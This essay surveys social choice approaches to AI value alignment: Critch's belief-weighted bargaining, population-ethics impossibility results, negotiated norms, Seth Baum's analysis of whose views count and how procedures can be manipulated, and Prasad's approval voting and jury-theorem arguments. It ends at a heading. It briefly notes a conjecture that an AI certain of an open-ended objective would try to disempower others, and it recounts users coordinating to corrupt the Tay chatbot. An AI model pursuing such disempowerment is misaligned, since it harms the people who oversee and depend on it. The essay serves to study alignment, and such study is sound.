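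The proof starts from Pareto-optimal policies, which can't be improved for one principal without making them worse for another. Since the robot may choose between policies at random, any such policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights, where each expectation uses that principal's own beliefs. Alice's expectation is 0.9 times what she gets if it rains plus 0.1 times what she gets if it doesn't, and Bob's has the two probabilities reversed. Whatever happens on a rainy day therefore counts 0.9w₁ for Alice and 0.1w₂ for Bob, so the shift in weights is already part of their original agreement.

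The update works like Bayes' rule for learning from evidence, except that Alice's correct forecast gives her more influence over the robot's goals as well as its predictions. After a second wet day with the same forecasts, the weights would be 81 to 1. After one wet day and one dry day, they would be equal again.

The theorem does not determine what Alice's and Bob's starting weights should be. A robot that served only Alice would also be Pareto-optimal, as Critch points out, so the two still have to bargain over the weights. Each will want at least as much as they could get from a machine of their own. The theorem also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen a weather report that Alice hasn't, she ought to learn from his forecast before she bets against it, and she might give up some weight in exchange for seeing the report.

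### Whether the loser would keep the bargain

Bob expected 27 when he agreed to the policy, but after the rain he gets nothing. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if people are still willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. Bob may accept losing a cake, but a nation that is losing influence over a powerful AI might try to shut it down or build its own. The weights can also become very unequal. Five wet days in a row would bring them to 59,049 to 1. A principal who was certain that something would not happen permanently loses all influence if it does.

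In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) simulated such a bargain in a small grid world called FrozenLake. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails 20% of the time because the ice is slippery. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. By then the first principal's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's, since 1/0.8⁸ is about 6. When the ice was slippery, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had thought this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

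Desai and colleagues then estimated how the losing principal would rate the bargain at each step by simulating 100 runs from each position under the loser's own beliefs. In the first case, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned and then dropped sharply. In the second case, the loser's expected reward vanished immediately. These estimates indicate when a loser would have a reason to quit, but the simulations involved no people, so they are not evidence about whether people would quit.

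One referee, in a review NIPS (2018) published with the paper, found it "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would agree to such a bargain or feel good about it. The referee thought that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them, and that they may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough.

Bob could also complain that the bet was a bad idea. He and Alice both liked it because each expected to win, and at least one was badly wrong, like the rival believers in Yudkowsky's thought experiment. If their utilities are on a common scale, the bet produces a total of 30 whatever the weather, while cutting the cake in half produces 40. A robot that averaged their forecasts would put the chance of rain at 50%, value the bet at only 15 for each of them, and cut the cake. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026)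 describes work by economists on averaging beliefs like this, including some that weakens the Pareto principle. The averaging robot overrides an agreement that Alice and Bob would both accept. That seems defensible if we respect unanimity because people know what is good for them, since they can know that and still be bad at forecasting the weather.

Principals may also gain by misreporting their beliefs. Another NIPS referee thought they would have reason to be honest, because accurate forecasts would give them more influence. Critch was less confident, and the cake example supports him. Suppose Alice claims to think that rain is only 50% likely. If it rains, the weights are 5 to 1 and she still gets the whole cake. If it stays dry, they are 5 to 9, which is close enough for the robot to cut the cake in half. Since she really thinks rain is 90% likely, her expected utility is 0.9 × 30 +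 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she reports honestly.

### Impossibility theorems about populations

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of people. Some decisions also affect who will exist, and philosophers have proved impossibility theorems about how to rank the resulting populations. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI used these theorems to argue against giving an AI any single, certain objective. He thought the problem mattered little for self-driving cars, but more for autonomous weapons, for software that helps judges assess defendants, and for systems that allocate doctors' time.

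His main example is a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unattractive consequences. Ranking populations by total well-being leads to the "Repugnant Conclusion". For example, two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, rank above ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each. Ranking by average well-being avoids this but leads to the "Sadistic Conclusion". If a population has 1,000 people at 100, adding another 1,000 at 90 lowers the average to 95, but adding ten tortured people at −100 lowers it only to about 98, so adding the tortured people ranks higher. Another of the six consequences is ranking a population above an equally large one in which everybody is happier.

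Eckersley considered several responses to this problem. Learning values from human feedback does not help if the machine still ends up with a complete ranking. A fixed rate for trading total well-being off against average well-being that looks sensible today could let the total dominate if the population grew. Some philosophers accept one of the consequences, as Michael Huemer does in defending the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much.

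He therefore wanted the machine to be uncertain. Suppose four moral principles require A to be better than B, B better than C, C better than D, and D better than A. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of these, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. The machine can instead leave some pairs unranked, but it must do so for at least two of the four. If it left only D and A unranked, the other three comparisons would still imply that A is better than D.

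This shows how much uncertainty is necessary, but not what the machine should do when it is uncertain. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. If the machine weighted each objective by its probability and maximised the result, it would have a single objective again. He also conjectures, without proof, that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, while an uncertain one will usually tolerate them.

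A defender of weighted sums can reply that many decisions hardly affect who will exist. For example, Alice and Bob's robot can give away a cake without a theory of population ethics. This reply is weaker for a medical system that decides on fertility treatment, and weaker still for the joint AI of two nations.

### Agreed norms instead of aggregated preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to aligning AI with people's combined preferences. They reject the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, which they identify as the usual technical argument for doing so. People may find two careers or two moral values impossible to compare, in which case no utility function describes their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational agent has to obey expected utility theory, which would mean an AI need not either.

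They add that what people tell a developer may not be what the developer needs to know. Suppose users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may measure enjoyment correctly, but it leaves out the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto.

The other objections are practical. Calculating what would best satisfy all of humanity is as hopeless as centrally planning an economy, and no developer with a realistic chance of building an AI that could try has an incentive to make it impartial. The attempt would also concentrate a dangerous amount of power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems, each of which follows norms that the people it affects have negotiated for that kind of system. For example, self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user but refuse to harm others.

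Critch could answer that bargaining and weighted sums are not really alternatives, since the principals bargain over his starting weights. Suppose the people negotiating a norm have utility functions and the same beliefs. If their agreement is Pareto-optimal, it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, even if they don't think of it that way. If it isn't, another agreement would have made some of them better off and none worse off. This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts those assumptions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not. They also care about how people reach an agreement and whether each of them could reasonably reject it, which a list of weights does not show.

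Other work makes weaker assumptions about preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* cites extensions of Harsanyi's approach to people who cannot compare every pair of options. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider an AI that will make a long series of decisions for several people, and they avoid comparing utilities between those people. They describe each possible policy by how often the AI would take each action in each situation. Together, these descriptions form a geometric shape. The share of the shape's volume that a person likes less than a given policy replaces that policy's position on a ballot. If Bob prefers a policy to 80% of the shape, multiplying all his utilities by a hundred does not change that figure. Alamdari and colleagues can then use the Borda count or approval voting, even though no one could rank every possible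 policy individually. This deals with the problem of scale, but not with the complaint that preferences are the wrong thing to combine. Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that this complaint is increasingly common among philosophers.

People who try to negotiate norms may not agree on any. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an AI could follow the norms people would have agreed on, and that people can use separate systems where those systems do not affect others much. They also expect norms to be easier to agree on than a scale for comparing everybody's preferences, which is plausible for traffic rules. But separate systems are no solution where one party's AI can seriously harm the other, as with Critch's two nations. In such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can only hope that the parties will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

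## Who counts, how views are measured and how they are combined

Every procedure described so far, from votes among learned models to negotiated norms, needs a list of people and a way to learn what they want. In 2017 Seth Baum argued that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to find. The result depends on three decisions by the AI's designers: whose views count (standing), how to find those views out (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

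Changing whose views count, how they are measured or how they are combined can reverse a decision, even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose five adults share a driverless car, and its makers want to know whether it should drive fast or slowly down their street. Three of the adults drive fast themselves and two drive slowly, so a car that copies the majority's behaviour will drive fast. But one of the fast drivers says, when asked, that people ought to drive slowly, so slow driving would win a questionnaire by three to two. If the street's four children count too, and all want slow cars, slow driving wins by six to three, even if the adults are still judged by their behaviour. Slow driving also wins by six to three among the adults alone if their preferences are weighted by strength and each slow driver cares three times as much as each fast one.

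### Whose views count

Seth Baum uses driving speed as one of his examples. He cites a study in which the energy efficiency of autonomous vehicles varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed them. A car that learns from its occupants may learn to drive fast, because the occupants save time while everyone else shares the pollution.

Designers usually propose to give standing to humanity without specifying which humans they mean. Including everyone would give standing to serial killers, who might teach self-driving cars to drive dangerously. But designers who exclude antisocial people have to decide who counts as antisocial, and ideas about madness and mental illness have changed greatly over time.

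Children are a larger group, with about a quarter of the world's population under 15. Elections exclude them because they supposedly cannot yet judge well, but excluding them from an AI's electorate could bias its values. For example, young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people. This difference hardly matters for a self-driving car but could matter for a chatbot or a security robot. Seth Baum thinks the exclusion may do little harm if parents have standing, since parents care about their children's future. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for small children and animals.

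Future generations are at greater risk, because people tend to value the distant future less than the present. The Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber those alive now. An AI that counts only the living might let them use up resources and leave pollution to their descendants. But if there were a hundred future people for each living person and everyone counted equally, the living would have about 1% of the total weight.

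Robots already manage livestock on some farms. If they learn their values only from humans, they could continue the current treatment of farm animals, or worsen it by replacing farmhands' empathy with managers' callousness. Robots that also learned from the animals might find kinder methods at no cost to the farm, or might conclude that the animals should go free.

Giving AIs standing raises the problem of Dr. Evil's copies again. Seth Baum reports one legal scholar's view that an AI deserves legal standing if it has complex social skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue a group's benefit. He also reports the opposite view, that nobody should build machines that deserve standing. If such machines exist and each copy has a vote, they could outvote humanity. Excluding them merely because they would win resembles apartheid, in which South Africa's white minority denied the vote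 to the black majority. Baum does not say whether that would be worse than including them, which could give them control of everything the procedure decides.

### How to find out what someone values

Seth Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, which found yearly discount rates ranging from −6% to infinity. If a policy would cause 100 deaths in fifty years, an AI using a rate of −6% would count them as about 2,200 deaths today. At 5% it would count them as about nine, and at an infinite rate it would ignore them.

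Some of this variation arises because the studies covered different things, such as money and health. Seth Baum attributes much of the rest to method, since some researchers observed behaviour and others used surveys, but he does not estimate how much. Averaging the results would not give a usable figure, because some are infinite and the average would be too. The median would be finite if most of the results were, but someone would have to decide to use it.

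The same difficulty can arise with one person. Seth Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will hurry, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and designers could argue that either one finds her real view. They could pick the method they think gives the better result, or make that method the default, as some governments do when they register everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. But then they have to decide whether saving time is better than saving energy, which is the kind of question they hoped society would answer for them.

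CEV, Yudkowsky's plan to follow what people would want if they knew more, is meant to remove such contradictions through further thought. Seth Baum objects that careful thought sometimes makes people's views worse. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded by reasoning that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. Benatar presumably did not want this before he took up the subject.

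Benatar is only one philosopher, so his case is weak evidence about what extrapolation would do to billions of people, and Seth Baum says that perhaps nobody yet knows whether such cases are typical. Baum also judges Benatar's conclusion by common sense, a standard that someone who trusts reflection would not accept. Even so, a designer who uses idealised views has to either decide when reflection has gone wrong or accept whatever it produces.

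The designer also has to choose whether the AI models people reflecting together or alone. Yudkowsky wanted it to model people developing their views together, partly because he thought company would make them nicer. Seth Baum replies that groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. Conitzer and colleagues have a related worry about correcting people's stated preferences. They ask whether the "true" values behind those preferences exist, and whether someone could use the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

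Some of those who might have standing cannot answer questions. A machine can observe the behaviour and brains of cows and frogs, but humans must guess what the observations mean. Future people have no behaviour or brains to observe yet, so somebody living would have to speak for them. A designer who gives future people a large say would therefore be giving it to their representatives, which raises the question of standing again.

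### How to combine the answers

Seth Baum repeats Condorcet's paradox and notes that weighing strength of preference could resolve it if designers could compare strengths between people. He also raises the problem of sacred values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. One person might think nobody may ever pollute excessively, and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. An AI that measures these views could find infinite strength on both sides, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. If the designer capped every preference at, say, 100 units, 101 people with a mild preference of one unit each would outweigh one person's absolute prohibition, which would misrepresent what that person believes.

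Grouping people can also change the result. Suppose nine of fifteen voters want slow cars and six want fast ones, and the designer divides them into three districts of five. If two of the districts each have three voters who want fast cars, the minority wins two districts to one. An AI company could produce the same effect by grouping its users by country or language. Counting individuals equally avoids this but allows a majority to overrule the same minority every time. The United States gives every state two senators, whatever its population, partly to protect small states from being repeatedly outvoted.

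Seth Baum's real-life example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it and was soon posting obscene and racist messages. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Baum calls this kind of learning a "vote early and often" system, because the most active users count most. For example, if 950 people send a chatbot two messages each and 50 people send it 100 each, the 50 supply 5,000 of the 6,900 messages, or 72%. With one vote per person, they would have 5% of the votes.

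He suggests that equal votes might have produced a better Tay. It is hard to be sure, because Microsoft never explained exactly what happened. PCWorld reported that the company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", and that many observers thought users had told Tay to repeat offensive phrases, which it then learned. If they were right, Tay also had a measurement problem, because it treated words that people dictated to it as evidence of how it ought to talk, and equal votes would not have corrected that.

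Equal votes are also hard to enforce online. If each of the 50 people opened 20 accounts, they would have 1,000 votes against the other users' 950. Conitzer and colleagues point to existing research on "false-name-proof" rules, which ensure that nobody gains by participating under several names. They note that such rules matter for votes over the internet but not for a show of hands in a meeting of colleagues.

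### Three reasons for consulting society

Seth Baum considers three justifications for having an AI follow society's views. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, designers may prefer not to make ethical choices themselves, and a crowd may be wiser than an individual.

His argument is most damaging to the second. A designer who refuses to think about children has still built a system that either counts them or doesn't. The designer also can't tell the AI to ask society who should count, because the AI would first have to know whom to ask. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted for it.

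A different objection to the wisdom of crowds is that claiming crowds give better results requires a standard of "better". The claim is circular if that standard is the crowd's own opinion. If the standard comes from somewhere else, the designer has already adopted an ethical view, which people who want everyone to have a fair say were trying to avoid. Seth Baum does not try to settle whether crowds judge well.

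Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that Condorcet's jury theorem applies to experts too. (This Baum is Kevin Baum, a philosopher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.) If voters make their mistakes independently, three experts who are each right 80% of the time do about as well by majority vote as 160 members of the public who are each right 55% of the time. A much larger public would do better than the three experts, but so would a larger panel of experts. We therefore cannot use the theorem to argue for the public over experts unless we know how good each group's judgement is. The theorem also assumes that moral questions have correct answers, so people who favour a vote because they doubt this cannot easily rely on it.

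There is still a weaker case for giving people a fair say. Seth Baum concedes that consulting society can reduce how far designers impose their own views, though he thinks this gives designers limited guidance. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum ask when such imposition would be wrong. They imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its user can easily buy meat elsewhere, they argue, the refusal does not coerce anybody, and a choice of differently designed assistants may protect users without a vote. However, their examples mostly concern an AI's own users. Being able to buy a different car does not protect a pedestrian from being hit by someone else's.

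### Whether a procedure can choose itself

The first procedure might matter little if people can use it to choose a better one. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, studied when a society would keep its own voting rule. In their model, people vote on whether to adopt a change, and a rule sets how many votes the change needs. Each person knows how likely they are to favour future changes and chooses between rules on that basis. A rule is "self-stable" if no other rule could win enough votes to replace it.

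Until 2000, school bonds in California needed a two-thirds majority, but the arrangement was unstable because voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. That year they lowered it to 55% with 53.4% in favour, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either rule.

Barbera and Jackson prove that every society in their model has at least one self-stable constitution if the rule for amendments can differ from the rule for ordinary decisions. But whether a voting rule survives depends on the amendment rule the founders chose. If 60 of 100 people want to replace majority rule, they succeed if an amendment needs 51 votes but fail if it needs 67. They say they are not trying to identify the best constitution. Their model also takes the list of voters as given, so it does not help decide who should count. They mention an earlier result by Semih Koray that, if people's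 preferences can vary widely enough, only dictatorial rules always select themselves.

A society can therefore improve its procedure from within, but it cannot justify the starting point that way. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum call this the "bootstrapping problem". Even a rule as basic as equal votes rests on a moral assumption that some of the people affected may reject.

### How much a designer still imposes

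A designer who chooses the AI's ethics directly, for example by making it utilitarian, must also decide whether future people and copied AIs count. Seth Baum makes this point himself, and concludes that these decisions may matter more than whether the AI follows society at all. His argument shows that social choice is not neutral, but it does not show that designers would do better to choose the AI's ethics themselves, because the alternatives to social choice are not neutral either.

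Procedures can also limit a designer more than he acknowledges. The shared car example had two options for each of three decisions, which makes eight procedures. Suppose a designer must pick one of the eight and use it for ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the designer can bring about at most eight of them, whereas a designer who writes the answers directly can choose any. The limit disappears if the designer may pick a different procedure for each question after seeing what people think. How much a procedure reduces imposition therefore depends on whether the designer commits to it in advance.

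A designer can also check how much the choice of procedure matters in a particular case. Seven of the eight procedures make the shared car drive slowly, and only the combination of adults, behaviour and equal votes makes it drive fast. Seth Baum shows that reasonable procedures can disagree, sometimes with terrible results, but he does not show how often they disagree. Where nearly all reasonable procedures agree, a designer has a fairly good answer to the charge of imposing a view. The check still relies partly on the designer's judgement, since someone has to decide which procedures are reasonable enough to try.

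### Manipulating the three decisions

In 2024 Seth Baum examined how people might exploit these choices. He counts as manipulation any action that changes society's aggregate values in favour of whoever takes it. People can manipulate the design of the system or, once it is in use, the population whose values it reads:

| | Through the design | Through the population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | Count only people likely to agree | Kill or intimidate opponents, or mass-produce AIs that agree |
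| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Spread disinformation or force people to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Draw districts that favour one side | None, because he classes tampering with the count as a change of design |

If several procedures are ethically defensible, designers can work out which one favours them and adopt it with a respectable explanation, without doing anything obviously improper. Seth Baum compares this to authoritarian governments that hold sham elections. Uncritical support for social choice could make such designers' choice of procedure look legitimate.

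Seth Baum's most extreme case involves two countries. The first builds a very powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive. The second has spent its money on weapons and uses them to kill the first country's population, so the AI then follows the values of the survivors. Baum thinks governments would rarely go so far to influence an AI, but might be tempted to if it were powerful enough.

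Past violence has already had a similar effect. Indigenous peoples would probably make up a much larger share of the world's population today if not for genocide. Seth Baum says they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, so an AI that counts everyone now alive will give those values less weight than it would have without the genocide.

His definition also covers teaching ethics and campaigning for votes for women, so he offers three tests for telling good manipulation from bad: whether society's existing procedure approves of the action, whether the action improves standing, measurement or aggregation, and whether some independent ethical theory approves of it. Killing opponents fails the first test wherever a democratic process has outlawed murder. Oddly, it is neutral under the second test if only living people have standing, because the dead no longer count. In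 a dictatorship, where the law does not come from the people, it fails only the third test, so social choice cannot be judged entirely by its own standards.

Seth Baum suggests a hybrid solution. An AI could, for example, aim mainly at the total happiness of all beings and follow society's views wherever this did not reduce the total significantly. This would stop a manipulated vote from authorising a massacre. But somebody would have to decide how large a reduction is significant, and Baum admits that people could manipulate other frameworks too. For instance, they might influence an AI that maximised happiness by changing beings' capacity to feel it. He noted in 2024 that few AI systems yet used social choice, and that those that did used it mainly for research, so most of these dangers were still hypothetical.

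### Moral considerations and people's opinions

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik agree with Seth Baum that consulting people does not avoid moral choices. They distinguish social aggregation, which combines people's views, from moral aggregation, which combines the considerations for and against an action. Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked child.

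Removing the photograph protects the child's dignity but hides a historical document. Leaving it up has the opposite effects, and also keeps a public-domain image available. If the program counts the points for each option, leaving it up wins by two to one. If any serious objection rules an option out, neither is acceptable. The program needs a way to weigh these considerations even if only one person's opinion matters.

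A platform might hope to avoid this by asking its moderators to vote. Each moderator then has to do the weighing, and the platform must decide whether to combine their reasons or their conclusions. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik do not work through such a case, but the choice can change the result. Suppose three moderators would remove the photograph only if it violates the girl's dignity and her dignity outweighs its historical value:

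| | Does it violate her dignity? | Does dignity outweigh history? | Remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First moderator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second moderator | Yes | No | No |
| Third moderator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The photograph stays up by two to one if the platform counts the moderators' votes on whether to keep it, but comes down if the platform takes a majority vote on each reason and then applies the moderators' own test to the results.

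Kevin Baum and Slavkovik present their view as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues. The difference seems small, because Conitzer and colleagues also treat the choice of participants and voting rule as open questions, and Kevin Baum and Slavkovik do not want to abandon social aggregation. They want designers to state their moral assumptions and let people challenge them. This can be hard when a model is trained on thousands of ratings, because nobody wrote the assumptions down.

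They also argue that some decisions should not be put to a vote. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed a condition he called liberalism, under which each person decides certain matters alone. He proved that no rule can always combine it with respect for unanimous preferences, but Kevin Baum and Slavkovik think it a sound guide for personal devices. Someone who considers nudity wrong should be able to make their phone block it, whatever other users think. This does not settle whether the platform should show "Napalm Girl" to everyone else. The girl in the photograph, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is still alive and has her own interest in who sees it.

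## Voting on the principles an AI should follow

People can vote on the principles behind a chatbot's answers, though not on each of the millions of answers it gives in a day. Mahendra Prasad, then a doctoral student in political science at Berkeley, proposed a framework for this in *Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem*, a chapter in a 2018 anthology on AI safety. Prasad argued that social choice is a "necessary tool" for alignment because even humans do not agree on ethical values. This is plainly true in a weak sense, since every designer ends up using some aggregation rule. The stronger claim, that many people should take part and that their votes deserve trust, needs further argument, which Prasad looked for in the work of Condorcet.

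### From principles to particular decisions

The framework combines approval voting with a four-stage sequence that Prasad takes from the philosopher John Rawls and from Kenneth Arrow. In Rawls's version, people first choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. They then write a constitution, pass laws under it, and leave judges and officials to apply the laws to particular cases. At each stage they know more about their actual circumstances. For a medical chatbot, the stages might look like this:

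| Stage | An example of what people would decide |
| --- | --- |
| Principles | Whether a user's safety matters more than their wishes |
| Constitution | Who may write the chatbot's rules, and what no rule may allow |
| Laws | Whether the chatbot may state the maximum dose of a prescription drug |
| Particular decisions | What to tell this user about this drug |

In the first three stages, voters could approve every proposal they find acceptable. The last stage happens too often to hold a vote each time, so the AI has to apply the rules itself.

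Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes this as giving an AI tiers of decision-making authority. People may delegate the rules for minor goals, but the "constitution" that fixes the AI's fundamental goals needs stronger endorsement. A wrong principle does more harm than a wrong answer to one user, because it affects every rule that people make under it. Prasad therefore tolerates some failures at the lower stages but wants very reliable voting methods at the higher ones. Prasad also considers adding chance to the vote to discourage people from misreporting their views, and accepts that designers must settle some matters, including standing, before anyone votes.

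### Consent instead of preference

Majority rule is easy to defend when there are two options. Prasad's working paper *A Re-Interpretation of the Normative Foundations of Majority Rule* (2019) lists four standard defences: it is fair in May's sense, it tends to select the correct option, it satisfies as many people as possible, and it lets as many people as possible live under rules they chose. With three or more options, most theorists read "majority rule" as majority preference, which can be cyclic: majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Prasad reads it as the consent of the majority, and argues that all four defences then carry over to approval voting.

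In the 2019 talk *Rational group decision-making*, Prasad illustrates the difference with three friends ordering a pizza. Two prefer pepperoni to cheese but would eat either, while the third will eat only cheese. The majority prefers pepperoni, but everybody consents to cheese, so cheese wins an approval vote by three to two. Prasad finds the same idea in Rousseau, who wanted an assembly to ask whether a law conforms to the general will, not whether it conforms better than some alternative.

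The talk also gives a real example, from polls of Republican voters before the 2016 US presidential nomination. Donald Trump led from July 2015 onwards when voters named their favourite candidate. When they marked every candidate they would be willing to support, he never came first, and in the last two polls before he secured the nomination he came last or tied for last.

However, a voter's ranking doesn't determine how many options that voter approves. If the two pepperoni lovers become fussier and approve only their favourite, pepperoni wins by two to one, although all three friends still rank the pizzas as before. Whether a voter approves an option may also depend on what else is on the ballot. Suppose five people choose how a chatbot should respond to questions about drug doses. Three would rather it refused than answered with warnings, and two prefer the reverse. All five dislike a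 third option, answering without warnings. Compared with that option, the first three find both of the others tolerable and approve them, while the other two approve only answering with warnings, which wins by five to three. Without the third option, the first three may approve only refusal, which then wins by three to two.

Approval voting thus satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives only if each voter keeps the same line between acceptable and unacceptable options. Prasad's formal result uses a version in which each voter sorts the options into these two groups and has no preferences within either. This version avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up universal domain, and it excludes the friends choosing pizza, since two of them like both kinds but prefer one. The best reply is that consent has a more natural line than liking does, because you consent to a contract if you would rather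 sign it than go without. But voters then need to know what "going without" means for an AI. It could mean having no chatbot at all, or having one whose maker wrote the rules alone.

A constitution also needs several principles rather than a single winner. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules that return every option society should consent to, which may be all of them or none. In their model, voters report how much they like each option and whether they accept it. The simplest rule selects every option that at least a fixed share of voters accept. Dong and colleagues prove that only rules of this kind judge each option independently of the rest and meet a few basic fairness conditions.

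Such a rule can pass something that a minority finds intolerable, so they also give groups a veto in proportion to their size. A quarter of the voters can block one of ten options if they all reject it and all prefer the same eight or more other options. In effect, a quarter who agree can block their two worst options. Dong and colleagues favour a variant in which widely approved options are harder to block. In their experiments on five datasets, including ones on elections and moral decisions, the rules that can in theory violate a principle such as minority protection did violate it.

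### Condorcet's jury theorem

The defence of majority rule that interests Prasad most is that it finds the truth. Suppose a statement is either true or false and each of n voters has the same probability p of judging it correctly. If they judge independently and vote honestly, the probability that a majority is right is the sum of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. With 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the probability that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, or about 22%. Adding the probabilities for seven, eight and so on up to eleven gives 75%.

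| Each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 51% of the time | 53% | 58% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

If p, each voter's probability of being right, is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the electorate grows. If p is below one half, that probability approaches zero, and adopting the minority's view would be better. According to Prasad, Condorcet worked out conditions under which minority rule is preferable.

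The theorem deals with one statement at a time. If voters instead rank three principles, A, B and C, by how likely they think each is to be true, a large electorate can produce Condorcet's cycle. The theorem would then imply that A is almost certainly more likely to be true than B, B than C, and C than A. Prasad notes in *Back to the Future* (2017) that Condorcet saw this difficulty. Prasad avoids it by having people vote on each statement separately, much as in approval voting.

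### Voters who copy each other

Independence is the most fragile assumption. Prasad imagines a class of three-year-olds voting on when to cross the road. The children know little about traffic and all adopt the opinion of a four-year-old bully, so their votes only show what the bully thinks. Prasad says it would be better to let the teacher decide, or to spend some years teaching the children about roads and freeing them from the bully's influence.

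Far less copying than this can do serious damage. Suppose that some of 101 voters always copy one commentator and the rest judge independently. The commentator and each independent voter are right 60% of the time.

| Voters who follow the commentator | Probability that the majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| None | 98% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 31 | 61% |

With 31 followers, the electorate is barely more reliable than the commentator alone, even though no voter is less competent than before. The other 70 voters can seldom outvote such a large bloc when it is wrong. In a public vote on AI principles, an influential video or a misleading explanation on the ballot could have the same effect as the commentator.

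### Whether moral questions have right answers

The theorem applies only to statements that are true or false, and many people doubt that "an AI should never deceive its user" is one. *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (Prasad, 2019) reports that Condorcet thought moral claims could have probabilities of being true, like claims in mathematics and physics. On Prasad's reading, one person can verify a mathematical theorem with very high probability but a moral claim only with low probability. Many people together, under the right conditions, might still establish some moral claims with fairly high probability. Prasad adds that one can use this view as a practical tool without believing it.

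A majority's reliability depends heavily on how likely each voter is to be right. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority among about 10,500 independent voters will be right 98% of the time. If that 51% falls to 49%, the majority will be wrong 98% of the time. A designer would therefore need to know whether voters are right more than half the time. Experience can show this for road safety, but for a disputed moral question there is no independent way to check the answers. Seth Baum raised the same difficulty about the wisdom of crowds, and treating the theorem as a practical tool does not remove it.

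### Honest, altruistic, informed and independent voters

Prasad responds to such worries by working on the voters as well as the voting rule. Condorcet wanted institutions that would bring society closer to the theorem's assumptions. He supported free schooling for everyone, to increase people's knowledge, and voting rights regardless of race or sex, to increase the number of voters. He thought deception acceptable only if it reduced deception and error in the long run. He wanted people to vote by post rather than in large meetings, because he expected meetings to produce factions that would stop their members thinking for themselves.

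According to Prasad, Condorcet also promoted altruism, which would help make votes sincere. Prasad adds that altruism matters because selfish or hostile people could use their growing knowledge to do harm. Altruism also affects which question voters answer, since a selfish voter can honestly and correctly report that a rule would be good for them without saying whether it is right.

In *Back to the Future*, Prasad models how good conditions might reinforce themselves. People vote on a series of statements. A correct majority multiplies everyone's probability of judging the next statement correctly by a factor q, and a wrong majority divides it by q. If 11 voters each have a 60% probability of being right and q is 1.1, a correct majority raises that probability to 66% and a wrong one lowers it to about 55%, so the expected probability after one vote is about 63%. According to Prasad's theorem,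 the expected probability approaches 100% over enough votes.

The theorem requires q to be less than 2p while p is fairly close to one half. This ensures that a mistake never lowers voters' chance of being right below one half, where majorities would usually be wrong and would lower it further. If voters are right 55% of the time, a q of 1.2 would break the requirement, because one mistake would reduce that to about 46%. The model therefore rules out by assumption the downward spiral that a pessimist would fear most. Prasad calls the model crude, says its assumptions are highly unlikely to hold in the real world, and offers it as a way to identify which institutions matter.

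### The Rae–Taylor theorem

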